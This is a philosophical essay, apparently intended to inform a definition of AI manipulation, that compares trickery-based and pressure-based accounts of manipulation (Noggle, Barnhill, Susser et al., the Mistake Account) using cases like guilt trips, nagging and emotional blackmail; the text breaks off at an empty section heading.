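# Manipulation as trickery or pressure: Noggle's and Barnhill's accounts and their use in defining AI manipulation

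## What a definition of manipulation has to explain

Manipulation is a way of influencing another person's choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people find objectionable. Philosophers accept roughly that much. They disagree about what more an influence needs before it counts as manipulation, and the disagreement is hard to follow without cases. The usual ones come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X instead. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten things he might try next, and five of them are enough to test a theory on:

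- He exaggerates the advantages of X and the drawbacks of Y.
- He makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip).
- He makes her doubt her own judgement, so that she will rely on his advice (gaslighting).
- He nags her, over and over, to do X.
- He makes it clear that if she does Y he will withdraw his friendship, or sulk (emotional blackmail).

One could reasonably call any of these cases manipulation, though the details can change that judgement. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps making Tonya feel guilty about wanting to do it is not manipulative. A good theory might also give people reason to change their minds about one or two cases, but a theory that excluded most of them would not be a theory of manipulation.

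The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry surveys the field, but its author, the philosopher Robert Noggle, is a party to the dispute. In 1996 he published a theory on which manipulators try to lead people into faulty states of mind, and another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, amended it in 2014. The entry first appeared in March 2018 and was substantially revised in March 2026. One small change was to add nagging to Irving's list, replacing an example in which he did Tonya a small favour so that she would feel obliged to him. Nagging is an awkward case for a theory like Noggle's because it is hard to find any trick in it.

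### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion is influence by offering relevant facts and reasons that the influencer believes are good. Coercion is influence by force, or by a threat so strong that nobody could reasonably expect the target to resist it. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates both with attempts to get money from a woman called Valerie, neither of which is manipulation. Rick, a charity worker, points out her moral reasons to help people in need. Cody says "your money or your life".

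Many forms of influence fall between Rick's and Cody's. In the law-review article *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that commissions will rise because shoppers stay out later on long days, or she can offer overtime pay. They count both as persuasion because the staff can weigh what she says and turn it down. If she threatens their jobs, she may be coercing them by leaving them no acceptable alternative. Whether she does depends on whether they have other job offers. Irving's threat to end a friendship would normally fall well short of coercion, since Tonya can lose a friend and still do Y.

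Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. Its relation to manipulation is less settled. Susser and his co-authors treat deception as one species of manipulation, but the philosopher Shlomo Cohen disagrees. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) describes a grumpy man who is asked by a passer-by whether the street leads to the market and answers "No clue!" although he knows that it does. He has deceived the passer-by but hardly manipulated them. Cohen also gives cases of manipulation without deception. In one, someone who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". That is true but gives no reason to let them go first, yet Cohen cites research in which the request worked about as well as one with a real excuse. Among Irving's tactics, exaggeration comes close to lying, while nagging need not involve any falsehood.

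In an influential 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King defined manipulation as, roughly, all influence that falls between persuasion and coercion, and much of bioethics followed them. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, points out how broad this definition is. Under it, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture manipulates her students, and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a bad day manipulates her. Todd gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will simply feel attracted to him, without inviting her to reflect on his choice of scent. Few people would call this manipulation. Todd suggests this may be because the man exploits no special knowledge of her psychology, or because anyone who agrees to a date knows that people dress up for them.

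Blumenthal-Barby proposes replacing the word "manipulation" here with "nonargumentative influence" and asking how each instance affects the person's autonomy and whether it suits the relationship between the two people. Anyone who wants to keep the word "manipulation" has to say which kinds of nonargumentative influence it covers.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Noggle distinguishes the identification question, which asks which influences are manipulative, from the evaluation question, which asks when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one can make an answer to the other implausible. If manipulation includes every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence, and the husband wronged his wife by cheering her up.

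Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, although doing so would quickly answer both questions at once. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, present Allen Wood's argument against this definition. People often explain what is wrong with something, such as social media, by calling it manipulative. If "manipulative" already meant "wrongful", this would explain much less. Wood also describes a politician who could have called security to drag a heckler out but instead silences him by skilful manipulation, which some people would applaud.

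A more promising view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that something about it always counts morally against it, even if other considerations outweigh that and make the act right on balance. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who has to find it. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, Irving may still manipulate her to save the city, but he ought to use an innocent method if one would work just as well. Others hold that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which can lapse altogether. Misdirection in sport is a plausible case, since a footballer who feints does nothing wrong. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas, holding that the presumption lapses in some settings and that elsewhere the wrong is real but can be outweighed. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically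 bad, because he uses the word broadly and much of what it covers helps ordinary social life run smoothly.

### Bypassing reason

Defining manipulation as influence that literally bypasses a person's reason would exclude all five of Irving's tactics, because each of them enters into Tonya's deliberation. When he exaggerates the merits of X, she weighs what he has told her. When he threatens to sulk, she considers whether she can put up with it. The definition is a natural one if rational persuasion works through reason, and it would clearly cover a subliminal message that sent viewers out to buy Coke without their noticing the message (real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker than its reputation suggests).

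On a looser version, manipulators bring non-rational influences into deliberation. This covers guilt trips, but it also covers much that seems acceptable. The standard example, from Blumenthal-Barby, is vivid pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packets. A smoker who already knows everything such a picture shows gets no new information from it. The picture influences her non-rationally, through fear and disgust, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Moral argument often works in a similar way. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end, and the feeling this produces may influence that person more than any fact.

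One could reasonably reply that fear of smoking is rational, because smoking is dangerous, and widen the notion of reason to include fitting emotions. But someone would still have to say which appeals to emotion are fitting and which are manipulative, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Many writers add that manipulation may *subvert* reasoning instead of bypassing it. Cohen argues against this with a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques believes that if there were no God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques follows the arguments correctly and takes his own life, as James intended. It is hard to deny that James manipulated him. But Jacques's reasoning was not impaired,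 so manipulation does not always involve damage to the victim's reasoning.

### Hidden influence

Perhaps, then, manipulation gets past the target's notice. In the best-known version of this idea, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional and covert influence on someone's decisions that works by targeting and exploiting weak points in how the person decides. They call an influence covert if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They allow that covertness may be a matter of degree, since people see through some attempts to influence them better than others.

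The definition has its attractions. A woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint knows why she did it, whereas someone who has been manipulated typically finds out afterwards, if at all, and feels played. The three authors think the harm lies in how the person decides, not in the result. Someone who secretly manipulates a friend into eating better and exercising leaves him healthier, but also less able to understand his own conduct. The authors think that manipulation always carries this harm, though a large enough benefit can justify it. The definition also fits gaslighting well, since Irving's gaslighting would lose much of its power if Tonya could see that he was working to undermine her confidence in her own judgement.

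The view can also account for the cigarette packets, which the looser bypassing view could not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that "hidden" is too slippery a notion to use in a definition. His objection raises the question of whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychological mechanism that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues give what seems a good answer. They say the government need not, because an ordinary smoker can tell roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. The health authorities want people to stop smoking, and are both informing them and disgusting them. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to order the warnings, hoping to move smokers on to drink, the influence would be hidden and the public would be right to feel manipulated.

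Guilt trips and nagging are much harder for the view to explain. Irving's guilt trip may be blatant. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone conceals nothing, since the parent can see both the method and the aim. Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation, as does ordinary usage.

Susser and colleagues have two replies. They suspect that people who openly guilt or tempt others have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed, which would make these cases unsuccessful attempts at manipulation. In the law-review article they are firmer. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and whose friends parade the finest martinis in front of him. If he cannot resist, they argue, his friends have coerced him. If he can resist but gives in anyway, he has acted on a bad reason. Either way, he knows what his friends are doing, and the decision is his own. They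 say the same of the blatant guilt trip.

The first reply may be true of some guilt trips, but it doesn't help with the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. The second is consistent, but it means that up to three of the five test cases don't count as manipulation. By the same reasoning, nagging must be either coercion, which is absurd for most nagging, or persuasion by bad reasons. The same applies to Irving's threat to end the friendship, which only works if Tonya knows about it, and to his guilt trip when it is blatant.

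Other philosophers have tried to defend the idea by arguing that the manipulator's intention is hidden, even if the influence is not. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones. Iago fits this account, since he poses as Othello's friend while arranging his ruin. Secrecy helps many manipulators, and it may explain why some manipulation is so disturbing to discover, but people also manipulate each other openly, as when a teenager who wants a phone says so every evening at dinner.

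### Trickery or pressure

Exaggeration and gaslighting look like trickery, because Irving gets Tonya to believe something false about X or to trust her own judgement less than she should. Nagging and threatening to end the friendship look like pressure. Tonya may have every fact right and give in because holding out has become unpleasant. A guilt trip can be trickery or pressure. Irving tricks Tonya if he convinces her that she has something to feel guilty about when she doesn't, but he pressures her if she knows she has done nothing wrong and does X to stop his reproachful looks.

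Noggle's encyclopedia entry presents this as a puzzle. Tricking people and pressuring them seem quite different, yet people call both manipulation. His 1996 theory and Barnhill's revision of it start from trickery. Other accounts start from pressure, and in 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by getting the target to make a mistake. It may also be that nothing unites the cases. Jongepier and Klenk take seriously the idea that they share only a family resemblance, and some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Noggle thinks one should accept two irreducibly different kinds of manipulation only reluctantly, after an honest search for something in common. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" would cover all five of Irving's tactics, but it would not explain why a lie about X and a month of nagging should count as the same sort of thing.

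## Trickery: Noggle's ideals account and Barnhill's revision

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) used eight cases to argue that manipulation doesn't always involve deception. He suspected that philosophers had written so little about manipulation because they assumed it does, in which case a theory of what is wrong with deceiving people would also explain what is wrong with manipulating them. One case is a swindle in which a man poses as a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her savings. The others include Satan tempting Christ to break his fast, an adult who sulks until his friend gives in, and the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The students supposedly paid attention to Skinner only when he stepped towards the door, until they had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle wanted to know what these cases share with the swindle, and what makes them wrong if not a lie.

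Noggle argues that manipulators lead people astray, and that they can do this in other ways than by getting someone to believe a falsehood. He pictures a person as having three psychological levers, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, which people ordinarily try to reach. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting. Few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions, so this usually means trying to move the lever further away than it already is. If he succeeds, the other person ends up with a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

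### The three levers

One ideal is that beliefs should be true. A liar tries to make someone fall short of that ideal, so lying is a form of manipulation on this account. A second ideal is that a person making a decision should attend to all and only those beliefs that are true and relevant to it. Red herrings violate this ideal even when they are true. So does leaving out something that matters, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on overheads and large salaries. Iago manipulates Othello's attention for much of *Othello*. He drops hints about Desdemona and Cassio until Othello sees a misplaced handkerchief, which he would once have thought nothing of, as evidence that she is unfaithful.

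On Noggle's account, desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Christ, for example, believes that he should go on fasting, and Satan truthfully reminds him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Satan is trying to make Christ's desire to eat stronger than his desire to do what is best, without changing his mind about what is best. Acting on that stronger desire would be akrasia, or weakness of will. Skinner's students similarly condition him to want to move towards the door without giving him any belief that he has a reason to. Noggle adds that the example depends on the absence of such a belief. If Skinner had come to think that his lectures were clearer from the doorway, his desire would have matched his beliefs.

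Emotions have two ideals. The first is that an emotion should be appropriate, meaning that it rests on true beliefs and is of the right kind for the situation. Othello's jealousy fails this ideal because it rests on the false belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful. An emotion can also be inappropriate when every belief behind it is true. In Noggle's example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her, though the cancellation warrants disappointment at most.

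The second ideal is that an emotion should make something stand out only as far as it matters. It comes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's work on how emotions direct attention, as when fear makes people notice an approaching tornado. Noggle's main example of a violation is a quarrel over dinner. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed that taking turns is fair, and Hansel chose last time, but he sulks anyway. He wants Gretel to feel sorry for him, so that his preference will weigh more with her than her own on an evening when hers should count for most. He may not be trying to change her beliefs, because she already knows what he would like to eat. Gretel ends up giving too much weight to one fact, his preference, without having any false belief about the restaurants, Hansel or whose turn it is.

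Hansel's influence can count as manipulation even if he doesn't hide what he is doing. Noggle rejected the idea that manipulation must be hidden from its target, because people can know that someone is tempting them and still give in. Blatant guilt trips are a problem for the hidden-influence view, but Noggle can easily classify them as manipulation if the guilt is more than the situation calls for.

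### Whose ideals?

Reasonable people disagree about what is relevant to a decision, and about whether a slight deserves anger or only annoyance. Noggle doubted that anyone could supply an objective standard, so he measured the ideals by what the influencer believes rather than by the target's own standard. On his final account, A acts manipulatively towards B if A tries to give B a belief, desire or emotion that A thinks falls short of the ideal for B.

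He had two reasons for this choice. The first is a parallel with lying. A woman who tells a stranger that the last bus has gone, believing that it hasn't, has lied even if the bus did leave early. Whether she lied depends on what she believed, and if lying is a form of manipulation, the other forms should presumably work the same way. The second is that people can then know whether they are manipulating someone. A rule against manipulation has little point if people can't tell when they are breaking it.

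Dunstan's doctoral thesis *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), which defends a version of Noggle's theory, supports the choice by arguing against the other two options. If the ideals were objective, medieval doctors who taught their apprentices that health depends on four bodily humours would have been manipulating them, because the theory was false. If the target set the standard, a liar who happened to repeat something the target already wrongly believed would not have acted manipulatively, because the target would see nothing wrong with the belief.

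On Noggle's account, therefore, no technique is manipulative in itself. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may be trying to get a listener to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, which Noggle calls non-rational counselling. If he thinks the listener already gives it enough weight, and he wants her money, the same speech is manipulation. Conditioning can be therapy when a psychologist uses it to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes she should do. Attempts to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason failed to distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from other emotional appeals. On Noggle's account, an appeal is manipulative when the person making it thinks the emotion is out of place.

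Noggle accepts that, on his account, a racist who stirs up fear of another race isn't acting manipulatively if he really thinks the fear is reasonable. He denies that this excuses the racist. Some beliefs are so indefensible that merely holding them can be highly immoral, and the sincere racist may be worse than a cynic who only pretends. Gillian Brock put a similar case to him, of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but believes in the product. Noggle replied that a sincere advertiser, if one exists, isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The advertiser's practices may still be wrong for other reasons.

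Barnhill (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, applies Noggle's account to a real ad. During the 2018 congressional elections, Donald Trump's political team ran an ad that showed pictures of a caravan of Central American migrants next to video of Luis Bracamontes, a Mexican man who had entered the United States illegally and killed two police officers. On Noggle's account, if the ad's makers thought it produced an appropriate amount of fear of Latino immigrants, the fear-mongering was not manipulative. Barnhill notes that it may seem to some people a paradigm of manipulation.

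Details of the case remove part of this disagreement. Commentators also called the ad misleading because it implied that a stricter asylum policy would have kept Bracamontes out, when he never came in through the asylum system. If the makers knew that, they were trying to produce a false belief, and Noggle can call the ad manipulative even if they were sincere about the fear. Dunstan replies similarly to Jason Hanna's example of a cult leader who sincerely believes that his recruiting methods, such as "love bombing", help people see the truth. A leader who love bombs recruits showers them with affection that he knows is exaggerated, so he knows they are forming false beliefs about how much the members care for them. He manipulates them even if he thinks they will be better off in the end.

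The reply does not help with an influencer who is entirely sincere. Hanna solves this by making the ideals objective, so that the cult leader manipulates his recruits whatever he believes. The example of the doctors and their humours shows the drawback of this solution. Noggle's own approach makes it very hard to know whether someone else has acted manipulatively. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, an observer would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concluded that people should examine their own consciences and not rely much on blame or punishment.

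### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

Noggle's account requires the manipulator to intend to lead someone astray. Marcia Baron and Kate Manne argue that this requirement is too strong. Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it, even if one is unaware of having that aim. Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. As Manne tells the story, it is plausible both that Joan is manipulating her relatives into feeling guilty and that she does not consciously intend to.

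The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could simply deny that Joan is manipulative. A better reply for Noggle is that people can have intentions without being aware of them. Dunstan imagines a husband, Joe, who tells his wife that she was promoted for her looks and that her friends talk about her behind her back. He denies that he is manipulating her. Much later, in court-ordered counselling, he realises that he was belittling her to feel stronger. He seems to have discovered an intention he had all along, and Joan could likewise have an intention she is unaware of.

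But Joan's case raises a second difficulty, even if she did intend to make her relatives feel guilty. She thinks that they neglect her, so she may well think that they *ought* to feel guilty. In that case, she is not trying to give them an emotion that she considers inappropriate. Noggle says that many children who sulk are not acting manipulatively for the same reason, since they sincerely believe that their wishes matter more than other people's. Anyone who finds it obvious that Joan manipulates her relatives therefore has a reason to doubt that the influencer's beliefs should set the standard.

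Recklessness is harder to accommodate. In another of Dunstan's examples, a busy waiter who only wants to get to the next table assures a customer that the vegetable soup is suitable for vegans. He doesn't know whether it is, and it contains butter. Noggle could perhaps cover this case, since he defines direct deception as asserting something one does not believe to get someone else to believe it, and the waiter has no real belief either way. But that definition applies only to assertions, and people can be just as reckless about the emotions they provoke.

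Dunstan's solution is to reverse the requirement, so that people act manipulatively if they influence someone *without* intending that the person stay close to the ideals. Taken literally, this covers far too much. It would make asking for the salt manipulative, because someone who asks for it influences another person without any intentions about the state of that person's beliefs, desires and emotions.

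In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk also questions whether manipulators must aim to make someone's reasoning faulty. A manager who arranges a school cafeteria so that pupils pick healthier food wants them to eat salad, and at most accepts faulty reasoning as a side effect. Klenk concludes that manipulators are negligent because they choose a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. Noggle can partly answer this by returning to the comparison with lying. A liar usually wants to be believed and has no interest in falsehood for its own sake, but he still lies if he knows that what he says is false. Similarly, a manipulator need only aim at a state of mind that he considers faulty. Whether this applies to the manager depends on whether he thinks the salad is getting more attention than it deserves, and he may well think it is getting the right amount. The requirement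 is even harder to apply to AI systems, which may have no clear intentions.

### Barnhill's revision

In her 2014 chapter "What Is Manipulation?", Barnhill kept Noggle's ideals but changed most of the rest of his account. She defines manipulation, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that the person influenced falls short of the ideals for them. The ways that person falls short must be "typically not in her self-interest" or likely not to be in her interest in the present context.

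The word "directly" separates two things that people call manipulation: changing someone's attitudes by changing her options or situation, and changing them without doing so. Joel Rudinow describes a case that involves both. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal, and the officer brings him in and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. Barnhill's definition covers what the man does to the officer, whose beliefs he changes, whereas he only puts the psychiatrist in a position where she has no choice. Noggle had drawn much the same distinction in a footnote, comparing it to the difference between riding a horse and herding cattle, so Barnhill makes explicit a limit already present in Noggle's account.

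This line is hard to draw. If Iago leaves the handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicions, he changes Othello's surroundings, yet this is clearly trickery. Perhaps the best way to save the distinction is that the handkerchief matters only because of what it leads Othello to believe, whereas the hospital's rules constrain the psychiatrist whatever she believes. The encyclopedia entry also raises the question of why a threat to end a friendship, which does change a person's options, should be any less direct an interference with her decision than a lie.

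Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt, so Satan acts manipulatively even though Christ resists him. Barnhill's word "influencing" requires that the target actually fall short of the ideals, so on her definition Satan only tries to manipulate. Jongepier and Klenk note that she also does not explicitly require intention, so her definition can include Joan and Baron's reckless manipulators.

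Barnhill takes the clause about ideals from Noggle, but not his view about whose ideals count. She thinks that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on that point. This is plausible, since most people would hesitate to say that a worried friend had manipulated them by raising a sincere but groundless alarm about their health, but many would say it of Hanna's cult leader, who is just as sincere. If usage is inconsistent, no single standard will fit all of it, and we should expect people to disagree about the sincere racist.

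Cass Sunstein had proposed that an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, Barnhill (2016) replied that the fault need not lie in a lack of reflection. Some responses are properly unreflective, she argued, and one can manipulate people by feeding such a response "bad inputs". For example, someone might fake a cry of pain to get sympathy. Nobody ought to deliberate before responding to a cry of pain, but sympathy for a faked one is misplaced.

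### Manipulation for someone's own good

The clause about self-interest is Barnhill's most distinctive addition, and it excludes cases that Noggle would include. Dunstan quotes her example of a president whose adviser believes re-election would be good for him but worries that he isn't trying hard enough. The president went to Yale and feels a competitive malice towards people who went to Princeton, so the adviser reminds him that his opponent went there. If she thinks a college rivalry should not influence an election campaign, Noggle's account implies that she is manipulating him, but Barnhill says she is not.

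Dunstan objects with a variant in which the opponent went somewhere else and the adviser lies about it. The lie benefits the president just as much, but it is hard to deny that she has manipulated him. Like Dunstan, Klenk reads Barnhill as saying that manipulation must harm the target's self-interest. If that were her view, manipulating people for their own good would be impossible, and Dunstan's objection would be decisive.

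It cannot be quite her view, however, because she says elsewhere, citing the 2014 chapter, that people can be manipulated for their own good. The word "typically" makes the two compatible, because it applies to the way someone falls short of an ideal, not to the outcome in a particular case. Being misinformed about an opponent is typically bad for a candidate, so the adviser's lie is manipulation even though it happens to help. The true reminder is different, because a competitive streak is often useful to someone trying to win.

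On this reading, the verdict depends on how one describes the case. Competitive feeling during a contest is typically useful, but letting an old college grudge affect one's conduct typically is not. The president is doing both, and the definition doesn't specify which description to use.

The most serious test is a case from the encyclopedia entry. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Noggle's verdict depends largely on how Irving does it. Tonya still believes that she has most reason to stay away, so it is her desire to return that falls short of the ideal. If Irving vividly reminds her of what her partner did, he brings her desire closer to the ideal, and this is counselling. If he invents a story that the partner has found someone else, he gives her a false belief and has manipulated her, however good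 his reasons. On this reading of "typically", Barnhill's definition gives the same result for the invented story, since people who are deceived about their partners usually suffer for it.

Neither Noggle nor Barnhill has to conclude that Irving did wrong overall. Noggle thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong because it degrades people by thwarting their efforts to believe, want and feel as they should. That fits the common reaction that Irving was probably right to tell his story, but that it would have been better to find an honest way. If Barnhill had made actual harm a condition of manipulation, she would have had to say that Irving had no manipulation to regret.

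By 2022 Barnhill had come to doubt that practical ethics needs to answer these questions first. She argues that philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition, and that a tidy one may exclude influences that people were right to complain about. For instance, if manipulation had to be hidden, an openly racist advertisement would not qualify, and a philosopher who lost interest in it for that reason would be guilty of something like malpractice. She recommends asking which feature of the influence made people call it manipulative, and then whether that feature is objectionable in the circumstances.

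In 2012, for example, Barack Obama's campaign sent undecided voters information about his positions on the issues each of them cared about most. Suppose everything in these messages was true. Whether they made anyone fall short of Noggle's ideal of attending to what is relevant depends on how much a voter ought to know about a candidate's other positions. People can argue about that without first deciding whether the campaign was manipulative. The advice does not end the older disputes, though. One question Barnhill recommends asking about an influence is whether the emotions it causes are appropriate, "and according to whom".

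## Pressure: the cases that trickery seems to miss

A doctor wants a patient to take a drug. She could rationally persuade him that he needs it, or she could force it on him. Instead she makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. The patient still doubts that the drug is his best course, but he agrees to take it to stay on good terms with her. Faden, Beauchamp and King used this case in their 1986 book to show what lies between persuasion and coercion. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they say that the patient finds it "awkward and difficult" to resist the doctor, but not "overwhelmingly difficult".

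Nobody has tricked this patient, since he correctly believes that the doctor would be upset if he refused. He gives in because she has made refusing unpleasant. The case suggests that manipulation lies on a scale of pressure, somewhere between rational persuasion at the bottom and coercion at the top. Joel Feinberg's longer version of the scale runs from outright compulsion through coercion and manipulation down to persuasion, enticement and simple requests.

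A scale like this needs a point at which manipulation becomes coercion, and Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed one in 1992. They thought that influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying to convince another person in good faith and applies calculated pressure to get their assent. It becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. By this standard, a doctor who threatens to be upset is manipulating her patient, but one who threatens to stop treating a serious illness is probably coercing him.

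Cohen argues that the amount of pressure alone cannot distinguish coercion from manipulation. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers him a million dollars for the same pair. The offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat, but only the threat is coercive. Taken literally, Kligman and Culver's wording makes the offer coercive too. They could fix this by restricting coercion to threats, since a person who turns the rich man down is no worse off than before. But then the line between coercion and manipulation depends on the kind of pressure as well as its strength.

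The scale also leaves out Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. This is a limited objection, because most of these writers say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King, for instance, had separate headings for manipulating people's options, their information and their psychology. The encyclopedia entry therefore treats the pressure account as the claim that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation, though perhaps not necessary.

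Even that is doubtful. A landlord who charges a small fee for late rent puts pressure on his tenants that falls well short of coercion, but he isn't manipulating them. The pressure account needs a further condition to distinguish the doctor from the landlord.

### Can the ideals account cover pressure?

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, counts nagging and peer pressure as manipulation and accepts that they don't seem to be deceptive or covert. For example, a teenager might ask for a phone every evening at dinner. The parent knows what the phone costs and how much the teenager wants it, and is understandably irritated. Peer pressure can be just as open. A group of friends might tell a boy that they will think less of him if he doesn't smoke. They mean it, he believes them, and he naturally minds. Noggle's 1996 ideals would lead one to look for a false belief or an inappropriate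 emotion, but the target need not have either in these cases.

Some nagging surely does produce the kind of fault that the ideals account requires. It may make the parent give the phone too much weight, as Hansel's sulking made Gretel give too much weight to his preference. Michael Cholbi has suggested that wearing down people's resistance to temptation can also leave them with faulty *intentions*, which don't reflect their considered values. But a parent can give in without ever coming to think that the phone matters more than it did a month ago.

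Emotional blackmail raises a further problem for Barnhill, who defines manipulation as "directly" influencing someone so that she falls short of the ideals. When Irving says that he will end the friendship if Tonya does Y, he takes away her option of doing Y and keeping her friend. That looks like indirect influence, which the word "directly" excludes. Joseph Raz drew a similar line when he wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options. But the threat only works because Tonya believes it and dreads losing Irving, and he produced both the belief and the dread by talking to her, which seems as direct as influence can be. Both descriptions are accurate, and Barnhill's definition doesn't determine which one counts.

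Suppose Barnhill chose the second description. Her definition would still exclude the case if Irving meant what he said, because Tonya's belief would be true and her dread would be fitting. It would clearly apply only if he were bluffing, in which case he would be tricking her.

In a 2021 article, Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works directly on a person's mind, from situational manipulation, which works through the person's circumstances. In one situational case, legislators attach a repellent amendment to a bill, which gives the bill's supporters a good reason to vote it down. Emotional blackmail is similar, since Irving gives Tonya a real reason not to do Y. Noggle leaves open whether the two kinds are one phenomenon or merely share a name.

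### Trickery or pressure, with an "or"

The simplest response is to count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow, who came up with the example of the man who wants a bed in the psychiatric ward, began with a definition on which manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness of their target. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if it exploits a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

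The change deals well with the landlord, who isn't playing on any weakness of his tenants. Its implications for Tonya are less clear. Caring about one's friends isn't ordinarily a weakness, and if the word covers anything that might move a person, the landlord is playing on his tenants' weakness for money. The requirement that the target be unable to resist is also awkward, because resistible pressure was supposed to distinguish manipulation from coercion.

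Several philosophers have followed Rudinow in defining manipulation with an "or", as either trickery or pressure. Such a definition doesn't explain why the two belong together, but that isn't always a fatal objection. The word "jade", for example, covers two different minerals only because they look alike. But people who complain of manipulation usually think they are naming a particular kind of wrong, and there may be no such kind if trickery and pressure have no more in common than the two minerals do.

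Patricia Greenspan says that cases of manipulation seem to be partly coercion and partly deception, rather than just one or the other. Her account fits someone who warns a friend that everyone will despise her if she leaves early, and exaggerates how much they will mind, but not an honest nag or a liar who puts no pressure on anyone.

Marcia Baron looks for the common element in the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing other people. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when a host says nothing while a drunk guest drives home. Liars and nags may well both go too far in this sense. But someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who has asked him to stop also goes too far, and he is a nuisance rather than a manipulator.

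### The Mistake Account

Noggle's own answer is that pressure and trickery both work by getting people to make mistakes. He first argued for it in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and his 2025 book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* develops it into what he calls the Mistake Account. The argument about pressure, which Cohen sets out before criticising it, goes roughly as follows:

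1. To press someone into doing X, one can reward her for doing it or attach a cost to not doing it.
2. If the reward makes X her best option, it is rational for her to do X, and she has simply accepted a good offer.
3. If the cost makes X her least bad option, it is again rational for her to do X, but she has been coerced.
4. Manipulative pressure is neither a good offer nor coercion. So even with the pressure included, X remains worse than the alternative.
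5. Anyone who gives in to manipulative pressure therefore chooses the lesser good. Noggle takes this to be akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what there is most reason to do.
6. An akratic choice is a mistake, and so is a faulty mental state. All manipulation therefore works by inducing a mistake.

The idea began in the 1996 paper, where Noggle treated Satan's temptation of Christ as an attempt to produce "motivational akrasia". The fault there was in the desire, whereas in the later account it is in the choice, so the later account can apply to people whose beliefs and emotions are sound.

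Many cases of pressure fit this account well. A boy may think smoking is worse than an evening of jeers, and smoke anyway because the jeers are happening now. The account explains why he might be angry with himself the next morning as well as with his friends. It can also explain why the landlord isn't a manipulator, because a tenant who pays on time to avoid a fee has usually made no mistake.

Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient is harder to classify. If he thinks a slightly warmer relationship with his doctor isn't worth the side effects, and takes the drug because he can't face her disappointment, he has acted akratically. But he may expect to depend on her for years and think that pleasing her is worth the side effects. Their description fits both possibilities, and they called the case manipulation without asking which was true.

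### When giving in is worth it

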